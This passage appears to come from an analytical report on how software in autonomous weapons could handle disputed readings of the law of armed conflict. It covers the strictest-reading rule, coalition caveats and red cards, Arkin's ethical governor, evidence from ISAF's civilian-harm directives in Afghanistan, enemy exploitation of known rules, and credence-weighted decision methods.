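|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Permits |
| Wide reading | 6 | 15 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Permits |
| Highest harm with lowest advantage | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Blocks |

Both readings permit the attack, so it is in S. A program that combines the highest harm and the lowest advantage from the two readings still blocks it, because it applies a reading that nobody holds. The safe procedure is to apply each reading from start to finish and compare only the verdicts.

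### How quickly prohibitions accumulate

Suppose there are three readings, and each forbids a contested act with probability 0.2, independently of the others. All three permit the act with probability 0.8^3 = 0.512, so a system that applies the strictest reading blocks about 49% of contested acts, though each reading alone forbids only 20%. With five readings the probability of a block is 0.67, and with ten it is 0.89. A strike may also raise several disputed questions. Two questions and three readings give six chances of a prohibition, which raises the probability of a block from 0.49 to 0.74.

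Real readings aren't independent, because military lawyers work from the same treaties, read each other's manuals and cite the same ICRC studies. Denmark has adopted the ICRC's "continuous combat function" criterion, so on membership of armed groups a Danish entry adds no prohibition that the ICRC's entry lacks. If all three readings always agreed, the chance of a block would stay at 0.2, and if their prohibitions never overlapped, it would be 0.6. If the three followed a common source on half the questions and were independent on the rest, the chance would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.488, or about 0.34.

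The number of readings on the list is therefore a poor guide to how restrictive the rule will be. A tenth manual that follows the ICRC barely restricts the system further and protects almost nobody whom the other nine don't protect, while one unusual manual can restrict it a great deal. Before authorising a list, a reviewer should count the acts that each reading alone forbids, because including that reading changes the rule only for those acts.

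These figures are shares of contested questions, and the share of strikes blocked may be very different. The same question applies to every depot that earns an armed group money but supplies it with no fuel, so the rule blocks attacks on all such depots or none.

### What coalitions do

Coalitions already use versions of the strictest reading. Goddard describes two pure approaches. In the first, the members agree on common rules, each as strict as the most restrictive member requires, which amounts to choosing from S. In the second, the coalition prohibits only what every member prohibits, and each state adds limits for its own forces. In *International humanitarian law interoperability in multinational operations* (2014), Zwanenburg calls these approaches "maximalist" and "minimalist" and notes that states usually combine them.

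Common rules are simple, but Goddard points out that they may restrain a state in operations for which the objecting member is not responsible. Members may also apply the same words differently, as happens even within one country's forces. Kathy Paradis, who was the legal adviser to an American carrier strike group in the Red Sea from late 2023, gives an example in Articles of War's *Legal Interoperability Lessons from the Red Sea* (2026). American rules of engagement direct the self-defence of a whole "unit", but the services differ in practice on what a unit is. Naval vessels hundreds of miles apart may belong to the same one. Software would have to define "unit" in code, and any definition would surprise some of the people who had agreed to the rule.

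After the common rules are set, each state formally reports its national caveats, though Goddard warns that the reports may not reveal every difference. Caveats are also classified, so Zwanenburg had to take his example from the press, a 2008 *Der Spiegel* story about German special forces who let a Taliban commander escape. A contractor without access to the caveats cannot complete the register for a coalition system.

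The "red card" comes next, when the coalition considers a particular target. A coalition commander reviews the proposed attack, usually at the same time as a red-card holder from each state whose people or equipment may carry it out. Each holder can veto the attack for their own state. According to Utrecht University's summary of a 2019 article by Jacobsen and Saugmann, each holder has a team of legal and intelligence experts who ask whether they may strike the target, whether they want to, and whether they can with the means available. To answer, they need the imagery, other intelligence, and advice on their own state's law.

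A red card differs from a place on a machine's list because only states that may be responsible for the attack hold one. If no Danish aircraft is involved, Denmark's view of who belongs to an armed group doesn't stop the mission. A designer could copy this by changing the list for each mission to include only the readings of states whose people, equipment or orders are involved.

For some systems, the law of state responsibility makes that list compulsory. When conduct is attributable to two states, each must judge it by its own obligations, so the same act may be lawful for one and unlawful for the other. Goddard cites *Jaloud v. Netherlands*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held the Netherlands responsible for its troops in Iraq even though a British headquarters had operational control of them. A jointly operated drone could put both states in the same position. If either state's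 obligations forbid a strike, that state breaks the law by taking part, so existing law already requires the drone to stay within both sets of obligations, as the strictest-reading rule would.

The last method is to divide the tasks by nation. The cluster munitions convention allows its parties to operate alongside states that still use the weapon, but a party may not expressly request cluster munitions where the choice of munition is within its exclusive control. A tasking program might be subject to the same limit if it assigned an American crew every strike that its own state could not lawfully make. That would depend on the treaty, because the general rule on assisting another state, as Goddard explains it, applies only if the act is unlawful for both the helper and the state it helps.

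### From the ethical governor to a chain of legal filters

Ronald Arkin developed his ethical governor, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army. When the robot's ordinary control software proposes a lethal act, the governor gathers the available evidence and checks the act against a list of constraints. If the act violates any prohibition, the governor blocks it. Otherwise, the governor checks whether the robot's orders oblige it to attack, and if they don't, the robot holds fire. If they do, the governor adjusts the weapon and aim point to keep civilian harm within an acceptable limit. Arkin's team demonstrated the design in simulation, including a scenario in which an unmanned aircraft held fire against enemy fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

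Arkin designed the governor to make a robot obey the law, and he assumed that someone else had already settled what the law required. If its list included prohibitions from several manuals, it would work in the pooled form that goes wrong in Case C. The governor is also unsuited to enforcing duties, because its obligations can only authorise an attack. A robot that fails to give a required warning breaches no constraint unless the designers have made the warning a condition of firing.

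The 2022 framework by Kwik and colleagues expands the single check into five filters, which remove decisions that

- breach a treaty;
- fall short of the commander's goals;
- fail to minimise civilian harm;
- cause disproportionate harm;
- choose a more harmful target where a less harmful one offers a similar advantage.

The system keeps a decision only if it passes all five filters, then ranks the remaining decisions by military advantage. A designer could add foreign prohibitions to the treaty filter without changing the rest.

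Case C shows a difficulty with this. In the paper's description, each filter works separately on the full set of decisions. The harm filter passes only the decision with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which is the gas. With the German reading loaded, the treaty filter removes the gas. No decision passes both filters, so the system does nothing, although German law would let the unit shoot. If the treaty filter ran first, it would remove the gas before the comparison and the system would shoot, so the order of the filters determines whether the system fires. Ties are also a problem. The formula requires a strictly lower ratio than every other decision has, so two options tied for the lowest ratio would both fail. The paper is a position paper and leaves verification of the framework to later work, so these are faults in a sketch that a careful builder could fix.

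The framework's separation of legal tests from machine learning is worth keeping. Neural networks may recognise objects and predict results, but explicit rules apply the law, so a reviewer can see which test stopped a strike. In a strictest-reading system, the log could also record which reading of the law ruled out the strike.

The legal filters are not fully separate from the scoring, though. Kwik and colleagues suggest training the system to score advantage and harm from examples labelled by human annotators. An annotator trained in American doctrine may give a high score for destroying oil that funds an enemy, while one trained in the narrower view may score it near zero. The legal filters then work on scores that already reflect one side's reading. To apply several readings properly, the designers would need separate labels for each.

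### Arguments for strictness

The Martens clause dates from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed wording to cover what the treaty left out. Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I contains a modern version, under which people in cases no treaty covers are still protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Defenders of strictness infer that an act is not permitted just because no agreed rule prohibits it, and that a machine should not treat disputed acts as permitted.

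The clause gives them only modest support. Lawyers disagree about its effect, and on the narrowest view it is only a reminder to states that customary law continues to apply alongside treaties. It also applies to cases that the treaties don't cover, whereas in Cases B and C there is a rule and the dispute is over what it means.

The argument from irreversibility is stronger. A force that wrongly spares a target can often attack it later, but nobody can reverse a wrongful killing, so waiting while lawyers disagree keeps both options open. This argument suits the oil depot, which will still be there next week, better than the bomb-maker, whose next device may kill people before the force has another chance to attack. Those deaths would be irreversible too. Strictness is easiest to justify where delay does little harm, and a designer could reserve the rule for attacks that a force can postpone.

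Governments may care more about how courts will rule afterwards. Goddard lists willingness to risk an adverse judgment as a separate reason states adopt different legal positions. A party to the European Convention on Human Rights faces binding judgments, whereas the UN Human Rights Committee's findings under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights are not formally binding. Two states could therefore agree on the law and still sensibly choose different lists.

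Applying the strictest reading protects individual soldiers less than it seems to, because a soldier charged over a disputed point in the definition of a crime already has a defence. Article 22 of the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, requires judges to resolve an ambiguous definition in favour of the accused. The soldier's state has no equivalent defence if another state or a human rights court challenges the strike.

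### Arguments against it

In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and France objected that no rule of international law allowed it to. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected France's objection in 1927, on its president's casting vote. It held that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed", so France had to show a rule that prohibited the prosecution. Applied to targeting, the principle would require whoever objects to a strike to prove a prohibition. The strictest-reading rule reverses that burden, because one body's claim that a prohibition exists is enough to rule out the strike.

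The objection is right that no state is legally bound to follow a reading it has good grounds to reject. But the *Lotus* principle doesn't stop a state from holding back voluntarily, and it gives little help when the dispute is over how far an accepted restriction extends. The objection mainly affects how a government should describe its system. A government that adopts the strictest reading should say publicly that it does so as a policy choice and not because the law requires it.

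A more practical worry is the power the rule gives to the bodies whose readings it includes. Because another reading can only shrink S, a body that wants fewer strikes can get them by publishing a stricter text, and a body that wants more strikes cannot offset this by publishing a looser one. The body that publishes the strictest text does not answer for the soldiers or civilians who die because a system did not fire. Including the ICRC on the list would give its views more force than many treaties have, since a state can decline to join a treaty or enter a reservation to it.

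The remedy is for the government responsible for the system to choose the readings on the list, give its reasons, and fix which edition of each text applies when it authorises the system. A new text would then have no effect until the government had reviewed it. This removes most of the outside author's power, but it also makes the rule less strict than its name suggests, because the government can leave out readings it finds inconvenient.

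### The Catholic debate on the safer opinion

Catholic moral theologians argued for more than a century over what a person should do when he is unsure whether a moral law forbids an act because respected authorities disagree. Tutiorists, from the Latin *tutior*, "safer", held that he must follow the opinion that forbids it, which is the strictest-reading rule applied to conscience. In 1577 the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina defended the opposing view, probabilism, which allows a person to follow a probable opinion even if the contrary opinion is more probable. An opinion was "probable" if good reasons or reputable authors supported it, and the term did not refer to a numerical probability. Later probabilists added that a doubtful law does not bind, which is close to the *Lotus* principle.

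Blaise Pascal mocked the probabilists in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57) because a penitent who searched long enough could find a learned author to excuse almost anything. The strictest-reading rule has the reverse weakness, because it lets a single author forbid almost anything. Rome condemned the extreme form of each position. In 1679 it rejected the loosest probabilism, which held that even slight probability was enough to act on. In 1690 it rejected the strictest tutiorism, which forbade a person to follow even the most probable permissive opinion.

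The theologians' exceptions are more useful to a designer than their verdicts. Probabilists generally applied their rule to doubt about whether a law existed or covered an act, but not where a mistake would injure someone else. Their standard example was a hunter who cannot tell whether the shape in the bushes is a man or an animal. He may not shoot, however likely it is to be a deer. The hunter's doubt is about a fact, and the presumption of civilian status now covers the military equivalent.

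The probabilists' rule and their exception each partly fit legal doubt about a strike. The doubt concerns what the law means, which would favour freedom to act, but a mistake would kill another person, which would favour the safer course. The danger to another person should count for more, because the theologians' penitent mostly risked his own soul, whereas in Case A the bomb-maker bears the risk of a wrong reading. In Case C, however, every course endangers someone, so advice to take the safer opinion doesn't show which opinion that is.

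In the eighteenth century Alphonsus Liguori, an Italian bishop, worked out a middle position in which a person may follow the permissive opinion if it is about as probable as the stricter one, but must obey the stricter opinion if it is clearly more probable. Under this rule one strict author can no longer rule out an act alone, but somebody has to judge how probable each opinion is.

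## What the strictest reading costs in operations and how an enemy can exploit it

No armed force appears to have published results from a machine that follows a stricter reading of the law than the force's own. The nearest evidence of how much a force loses by doing this comes from soldiers and aircrews whose commanders held them to tighter limits than their states thought the law required. Such limits are common, and Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains that rules of engagement are more restrictive than the law because they also include policy and operational limits.

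The best documented example, Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010, is only an analogy. The limits there mostly governed when and how troops could fire at enemies who were lawful targets on any reading, but in Cases A and B the strictest reading protects the bomb-maker and the oil depot themselves. Soldiers can also misunderstand a limit or make an exception to it, whereas software applies whatever its designers wrote.

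### Afghanistan, 2009 and 2010

In May 2009 an American air raid during a long firefight in Farah province killed at least 26 civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), US Central Command found the strikes lawful but urged commanders to put avoiding civilian casualties first unless they faced a direct or imminent threat.

General Stanley McChrystal took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition, that June and issued a tactical directive in July. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) reports that the directive allowed the bombing of residential compounds only under very limited conditions. If Taliban fighters took cover in a compound, troops could break contact and wait them out instead of calling for aircraft. Commanders could still protect troops engaged in direct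 combat.

His successor, General David Petraeus, replaced the directive in August 2010. The new directive, excerpted in ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010), required the commander approving a strike to determine that no civilians were present. A commander who could not tell could approve the strike only under two conditions, which ISAF kept secret except to say that they concerned the risk to its own and Afghan forces. This rule is stricter than proportionality, which tolerates some expected civilian harm. The African Union's mission in Somalia also restricted certain weapons in populated areas, according to *Minimizing civilian harm in populated areas* (2017).

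The U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) is the fullest account of the 2009 directive's effects. It draws on interviews with commanders and troops in Afghanistan in early 2010 and an analysis of ISAF's casualty records. It compares the first six months of 2010 with the same months of 2009 to allow for the winter lull in fighting. The number of civilians killed or wounded in air attacks fell by about 50 per cent. The fall was 73 per cent for fixed-wing aircraft supporting ground troops and 30 per cent for helicopters. The helicopter total includes a single attack in Uruzgan that killed 23 civilians and wounded 12.

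These falls are more striking because ISAF was growing and fighting more often at the time. The researchers infer that the directive had a positive effect on air attacks, but they also describe the link as "not necessarily causal", and a comparison of two periods can't settle the question. They found little new in the directive's text, and suggest that McChrystal's constant attention to the subject may have mattered more. Software would apply a coded limit without such reminders, so the limit might reduce civilian casualties more than the same words did on paper, and also hamper operations more.

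Total civilian casualties caused by ISAF stayed roughly level over 2009 and the first half of 2010. Air attacks did less harm, but troops shot more civilians at checkpoints and near convoys, often because a driver had not understood a signal to stop. Another directive had told ground troops to stop firing warning shots. The regional command in southern Afghanistan believed this ban increased civilian casualties by leaving troops with fewer options before lethal force. That was an opinion rather than a measurement, but *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper from the American military's Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis (JCOA) division, also says that some guidance inadvertently took away nonlethal options. Case C has the same problem, because the strictest reading rules out the tear gas.

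### Targets forgone

A strict rule can make a force give up targets, slow it down, expose its troops to more danger, and lead users to switch the system off.

Nobody knows how many attacks ISAF units gave up. The Defense Department's researchers point out that official reports commonly asked only for bad news, so the records do not show how often a unit held fire and avoided harming civilians. Any estimate for a machine therefore has to start from an assumption. Let N be the number of proposed attacks that the state's own reading permits, and d the share of them that another reading on the list forbids. Let r be the share of blocked attacks that staff can replace with a different lawful attack that achieves the same purpose. Then

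attacks forgone = N × d × (1 − r)

The figures below are invented.

| | War between regular armies | Campaign against an armed group's oil income |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed attacks (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Disputed share (d) | 5% | 40% |
| Blocked | 50 | 400 |
| Share replaced (r) | 50% | 10% |
| Forgone | 25 | 360 |

The disputed share is probably low in a war between regular armies, since no reading on the list protects a tank. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* observes that such wars often depend on destroying equipment, and that identifying a tank or an ammunition depot mostly means recognising the object. A campaign against an armed group's income would raise the disputed share sharply.

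The share of ruled-out attacks that staff can replace also varies. In Case A the force can attack the workshop instead of the bomb-maker, but in Case B it may have no substitute for attacking the depot.

Counting attacks can understate the loss. If each disputed target in the first column is worth three ordinary ones, the 25 forgone attacks are 2.5 per cent of all attacks but about 7 per cent of the military value (75 of 1,100 units). Software can log every attack it blocks, so a force that used a strict rule could soon replace the assumed 5 per cent with a measured figure.

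Forgoing an attack may also harm civilians. Some American units in Afghanistan reported that local people had urged them to attack the Taliban, but higher authorities refused to allow it because of the risk to civilians. The commanders said these people concluded that the coalition was not protecting them.

### Delay

When Defense Department researchers pressed troops for specific complaints about the 2009 directive, most described delays in getting air support or a fear of such delays. Most ground troops expected help to come but worried it would be late.

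Commanders caused some of the delay by adding their own approval requirements. One Army brigade required a field-grade officer, a major or above, to clear every weapon dropped from the air. In another case, a controller on the ground asked for a 2,000-pound bomb after several 500-pound bombs failed to have the effect he wanted. An officer at headquarters who had not been following the fight thought the request too aggressive and told him to use another 500-pound bomb.

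A machine can compare the verdicts of several readings almost instantly, but a stricter reading often requires facts that the state's reading doesn't, and gathering them takes time. In Case A, staff would have to find out whether the man is building a bomb for a particular attack, or when he leaves the workshop. In Case B, they could spend days watching to see whether the group's own trucks refuel at the depot. The delay is more dangerous in Case A, where the bomb-maker's devices may already be on their way to the road.

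### Danger to the force's own troops

According to JCOA, the available data suggested that efforts to reduce civilian casualties in Afghanistan had "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness or increase in friendly force casualties". Defenders of the strictest reading can cite this finding, but it's hard to check. The JCOA paper summarises earlier studies and gives no figures for friendly casualties. The Defense Department released its 2010 report with large parts withheld, including a chart of one special operations task force's casualties per operation. The two are also not independent, because Larry Lewis wrote the JCOA paper and worked on the 2010 report.

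A fair test would need an estimate of how many ISAF soldiers would have died without the directives. Raw totals can't provide that estimate, because troop numbers and the pace of fighting both rose. Even with no apparent increase overall, some fights could have become more dangerous. The 2010 study concludes more cautiously that forces can often, but not always, protect civilians without harm to the mission or to themselves, and it found that units accepted more risk to do so. In Kandahar, for example, a driver who was arguing with his wife came out of a side street straight at a convoy. The soldiers realised that he was distracted, so one of them called out "brace for impact!" and they let the car hit them.

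The finding also comes from a force that kept its right of self-defence. Both directives let commanders protect their troops, and Petraeus told his subordinates to reinforce that right. A strictest-reading system has no such exception unless its designers write one. Without one, it would hold fire in Case C even while the fighters behind the crowd were shooting at the unit. Nothing in the Afghan evidence suggests that troops would be as safe under that rule. The designers could let the system switch to the state's reading when the unit is under fire, but they would then have to define "under fire" in a way that users could not stretch.

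People may also blame a strict rule for losses it didn't cause. During a firefight at Ganjgal in September 2009, troops believed they had been denied air support because of the tactical directive. A military investigation found that communications had broken down at a higher headquarters, and the directive expressly permitted force in the troops' situation. A log showing whether the strict rule blocked a request would help settle such disputes.

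### Users who work around the rule

The Afghan study describes several workarounds, though none is an exact counterpart to a soldier switching off a machine. One ground unit said it was simpler to release the aircraft and use other weapons when it heard a particular pilot's voice on the radio. Another unit attacked an insurgent-occupied compound after village elders helped confirm that the residents had fled. The unit thought it was breaking the directive, which in fact allowed the attack, but went ahead because it believed the attack served the wider strategy.

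American troops also had their own national rules on self-defence, which defined an imminent threat more broadly than ISAF's did. If troops from other countries faced hostile intent but no immediate danger, they had to rule out concerns about collateral damage and meet ISAF's other conditions before firing. American troops in the same position could fire in self-defence without meeting all of them. After an air strike near Kunduz in September 2009 killed about 30 civilians around two fuel tankers, ISAF redefined "troops in contact" to stop units from using self-defence criteria in situations they did not cover.

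Users of a strict machine could get around it by labelling a planned strike as self-defence or choosing a weapon that doesn't run the check. If they turn to mortars because a precise missile is unavailable, civilians may be worse off than under a looser rule. Switching off the whole system would also remove its checks for factual mistakes, such as confusing a school bus with an armoured vehicle. Designers can limit that damage by keeping the legal readings separate from the checks on facts, and by recording who turned off which.

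Troops sometimes obeyed restrictions they wrongly believed were in the directive, and mid-level commanders issued "clarifying" guidance that their troops found even tighter. Petraeus responded in 2010 by forbidding subordinate commanders to tighten his guidance without his approval. Software won't add restrictions of its own, but staff who see only the word "blocked" may guess at the reason and stop proposing similar targets, including some that every reading allows. The display should therefore show which reading and which fact blocked the strike.

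### What national caveats cost a coalition

States that keep national caveats also restrict themselves more than their allies do. Most evidence on how this hampers operations is descriptive, and reliable figures for missions lost or delayed because of caveats are hard to find. Defense One's *In Coalition Ops, Civilian Protections Are Only as Strong as the Weakest* (2019) warns of parallel tasking cycles (more than one process for assigning missions within a coalition) and of surprises about what partners are willing to do. L'Osservatorio's *Reducing Civilian Harm in Multinational Coalition Operations* summarises a report by CIVIC, an organisation concerned with civilians in conflict, which found that separate national rules and caveats can cause confusion and frustration.

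Caveats are hard to measure partly because the standard of comparison changes. Fermann, in *Regulation of the Use of Force in Military Organization and Coalition Forces*, measures a caveat against the coalition's own rules of engagement. According to AIN's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009), Royal Air Force commanders said that ISAF's July 2009 change brought its rules into line with strict procedures the British had long followed. By Fermann's standard, the British caveat had largely disappeared because ISAF had tightened its rules while British procedures stayed the same.

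A machine could reduce surprises, because partners could run a proposed mission through the software beforehand to see whether it would refuse. But if every partner's system used the same strict list, a coalition could no longer pass a refused mission to another force. In the formula above, r would fall and more blocked attacks would be forgone. A list limited to the states involved in each mission avoids much of this loss.

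### An enemy who learns the rule

The exploitation argument is that an enemy who discovers a fixed restriction will move fighters and equipment to wherever it protects them. Armed forces and insurgents did this long before anyone proposed a machine that applies the strictest reading. In 2003, according to JCOA, the Iraqi military used human shields, misused protected symbols such as the Red Crescent, and placed equipment in protected sites. These tactics exploited protections that all sides accept.

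The strictest-reading rule gives an enemy more to exploit, since any one reading on the list is enough to protect him. An armed group could keep its bomb-makers away from the planning of particular attacks, or refuel its trucks somewhere other than the depot that earns its money. Neither change requires the group to break the law of war, though they do complicate its supply system. In Case C, by contrast, the fighters force civilians in front of them, which is a serious violation.

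In all three cases, the disputed share of targets rises as the enemy adapts. If it rises from 5 to 15 per cent in the war between regular armies, and staff can still replace half the blocked attacks, the number of attacks forgone rises from 25 to 75. An estimate of forgone attacks based on where the enemy kept its assets before the rule took effect will therefore be too low.

Spokesmen for the coalition in Afghanistan described a different tactic. According to the Pulitzer Center, ISAF's Richard Blanchette said that the Taliban deliberately staged attacks that would lead to civilian casualties. A military spokesman named Smith told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that the insurgents were trying to get coalition troops "to escalate the fight inside villages". When asked whether the new directive would encourage them to take cover behind civilians, he replied, "They already are." Both men were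 defending their own side's policy, but the tactic they describe makes sense. An enemy among civilians gains shelter if the attacker holds fire, and a grievance to exploit if the attacker kills civilians. A strict rule makes the attacker more likely to hold fire, which helps an enemy who mainly wants to protect a weapon but hinders one who is trying to provoke an air strike.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an enemy can learn a machine's rule more easily than the rules human forces follow. An enemy can already read the ICRC's guidance and the American manual, and ISAF released parts of its directives to the press. A machine's rule might be harder to find out if the government keeps the list of readings secret.

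An enemy can also infer a force's rules by watching which targets survive, but a target may survive for reasons unrelated to the law, such as bad weather or a shortage of aircraft. Suppose a force attacks one in ten of the exposed targets that its rules allow, and each decision is independent. The enemy would have to see 22 targets of one kind survive before the chance of them all surviving, if the rules allowed attacks on them, fell below 10 per cent (0.9^22 ≈ 0.098). If the force attacks half of the exposed targets its rules allow, four survivors are enough (0.5^4 ≈ 0.06). A force with many cheap autonomous weapons may attack a larger share of the targets it finds, which would reveal its rules sooner.

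A human commander and a program differ more once the enemy has learned the rule. The commander might make an exception, so a fighter who shelters behind a published restriction still runs some risk. Every copy of the program will respond the same way until somebody changes it, so the enemy can rely on what it learned in one town throughout the theatre.

Designers could make the machine less predictable by letting it ignore the strict rule at random, but it would then sometimes carry out attacks the rule exists to prevent. ISAF took a better approach in 2010, when it published the general restriction and kept the exceptions secret. A government could do the same with exceptions for self-defence, provided its own reviewers and the allies using the system can see them.

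### How far the replies go

Public military manuals make any force that follows the law partly predictable, which weakens the exploitation argument against the strictest reading. An enemy can also shelter behind whatever the state's own reading protects. Replacing the strictest reading with the state's reading reduces the number of protected places, but an enemy can still exploit those that remain.

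A second reply relies on Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, under which one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. If fighters hide behind a crowd, the people in the crowd keep their protection. This is a good answer to anyone who wants the machine to stop counting human shields as civilians. But the article preserves existing duties without adding to them, so it doesn't show that a state must adopt stricter readings than its own. A critic can fully accept this rule and still object to protecting the depot in Case B.

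The remaining reply is that looser readings also have strategic disadvantages. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) estimated that an incident in which coalition forces killed two civilians led to about six additional insurgent attacks over the next six weeks in an Afghan district of 83,000 people. The increase did not appear immediately, and incidents elsewhere did not increase violence in the district. The researchers took this as evidence that enemy propaganda was not the cause, and concluded that avoiding civilian harm may reduce insurgent recruitment.

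They found no similar reaction in Iraq, but in 2012 two of them, Condra and Shapiro, reported that insurgent violence there rose after the coalition caused civilian casualties and fell after insurgents caused them. The evidence for Iraq is therefore mixed, and a planner shouldn't apply the Afghan estimate to another war.

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* used declassified records of tips that Iraqis gave to coalition forces in thirteen provinces over sixty weeks in 2007 and 2008. People gave fewer tips after coalition forces killed civilians and more after insurgents did. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, likewise found that Afghans harmed by insurgents passed more intelligence to the security forces. If people blame the insurgents for endangering them, an enemy that shelters among civilians loses some secrecy.

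Civilians do not always blame the side that put them in danger. *Recounting the Dead* cites survey work in Afghanistan showing that ISAF lost support when it caused civilian casualties, while the Taliban did not lose comparable support for the casualties they caused. That makes it riskier for an attacker to fire at a shielded target and expect civilians to blame the enemy.

A force that kills many civilians may also lose freedom of action later. The Defense Department's researchers cite two examples from air campaigns against states. Commanders heavily restricted air strikes in Baghdad after the bombing of the Amariyah bunker in 1991, and repeated civilian casualties in 1999 threatened to split NATO during its campaign over Kosovo. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) argues that reducing civilian harm would help American forces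 in high-intensity wars too, partly by giving adversaries less material for propaganda. The 2010 study predicts that commanders would give civilian casualties less weight in a war against an equally strong enemy than in a counterinsurgency, but would still be concerned about them.

All this evidence is about killing civilians, so it supports a strict reading only where that reading keeps civilians alive. In Case A, it somewhat supports waiting until the bomb-maker's neighbours are out of danger. In Case B, it gives little reason to spare the depot if nobody is nearby, although burning the oil could still hurt the traders who buy it. In Case C, it favours the American reading if tear gas would spare civilians the unit might otherwise shoot.

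## Weighting the readings by how likely each is to be right

Under the strictest-reading rule, a prohibition counts the same whether nearly every military lawyer accepts it or only its author does. Credence weighting is meant to correct this. The methods come mostly from the philosophy of moral uncertainty, but the legal scholar Courtney Cox applied them to courts in *The Uncertain Judge* (2023). She asks what should be done by a judge who knows all the facts, laws and theories of adjudication but doubts which theory is right. A designer facing Case A is in a similar position, because the facts about the bomb-maker are settled but the law is in dispute.

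Suppose the designers assign a credence of 0.55 to the view that attacking him at home is lawful, and 0.45 to the view that he is a protected civilian. These figures and all the values in the three cases below are invented. Treaty gaps in the register, such as the one on dams, get no credences.

### Following the most credible reading

The simplest method is to pick the reading with the highest credence and do what it permits. Philosophers call the moral version "My Favourite Theory". In Case A it permits the attack at a credence of 0.55, just as it would at 0.95. A government that trusts its own lawyers will usually give its own reading the highest credence, so the method mostly selects the state reading.

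The result also depends on how the designers count the readings. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) show that splitting a theory with 60 per cent credence into two versions with 30 per cent each can make a rival with 40 per cent the favourite. This could easily happen in Case A, because there are two ways to argue that the attack is lawful. Suppose the designers put 0.30 on the view that the man's work for the group makes him a member, and 0.25 on the view that bomb-making is itself direct participation. The ICRC's reading, at 0.45, becomes the favourite and the machine holds fire, even though the designers still put 0.55 on the attack being lawful.

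In 2014 the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two theories as one only if the person deciding is certain that they will never give different answers. By that test, the two arguments about the bomb-maker are separate theories, because they give different answers about a bomb-maker who belongs to no group. MacAskill and colleagues give an extreme example of the problem, in which someone has 2 per cent credence in one theory and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of its rival. The method follows the first theory even when all 98 versions agree on a different answer.

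An obvious fix is to add up the credence behind each act and choose the act most likely to be permissible. This works better in ethics than in targeting, where it gives the same result as the strictest reading because nearly every reading permits holding fire. Where they all do, holding fire is permissible with credence 1, which no disputed attack can match. Gustafsson and Torpman's version also gives this result. If the favourite theory permits both options, their rule uses the next most credible theory that requires one of them, so the ICRC's prohibition would decide Case A even at a credence of 0.05.

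The law of war consists mostly of prohibitions and seldom requires anyone to attack. A method based only on legality therefore never gives a reason to accept legal risk. For the method to give a different answer than the strictest reading does, its designers have to include military benefit.

Gustafsson, who once defended this method, has since abandoned it. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an argument that also applies to a state waiting for a court to rule. Suppose the state gives two readings equal credence and expects a judgment that will raise one of them to 0.6, without knowing which. It will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the newly favoured reading and 1 on the other, and a cautious option, worth 4 on both. If it follows the favoured reading, it will always take the bold option. But if the first reading is correct, the judgment has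 only a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so the policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is less than 4. The same is true if the second reading is correct, so the state knows before the judgment that its policy has a lower expected value than always choosing the cautious option.

### Expected value and the credence threshold

MacAskill and colleagues recommend choosing the option with the highest average value, where each theory's valuation counts in proportion to its credence. This requires values that can be compared across theories. For Case A, let the attack be worth 4 if it is lawful and cost 10 if it is not, and let continued watching be worth 0. The expected value of the attack is

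0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 10 = −2.3

so the machine holds fire, even though the attack is more likely lawful than unlawful.

In general, with credence p that the attack is lawful, benefit b and loss l, attacking is better than watching only if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × l. That is the same as requiring

p > l / (b + l)

which here is 10/14, or about 0.71. A credence threshold is therefore an expected-value rule with the stakes fixed in advance. A designer who demands a credence of 0.9 has decided that an unlawful attack costs nine times what a lawful one gains, even if he never wrote down either number. A single threshold for all targets also ignores how much each attack would achieve.

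The answer depends heavily on the loss. The benefit stays at 4 in every row below.

| Loss if unlawful | Expected value at credence 0.55 | Credence needed to attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −6.8 | 0.83 | Hold fire |
| 10 | −2.3 | 0.71 | Hold fire |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.56 | Hold fire |
| 4 | +0.4 | 0.50 | Attack |

Cutting the loss from 10 to 4 reverses the decision without any change in the legal analysis. Whoever sets the values decides the case.

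Two engineers can also get different answers from the same pair of numbers. The bombs stop whether or not the attack was lawful, so the loss of 10 has to be what remains after subtracting that benefit of 4, which puts the wrong itself at 14. If a second engineer takes 10 as the wrong itself and counts the benefit either way, the expected value is 4 − 0.45 × 10 = −0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.6. At a credence of 0.65, the second engineer's program attacks and the first's does not. The specification has to state whether the benefit has already been subtracted from the loss.

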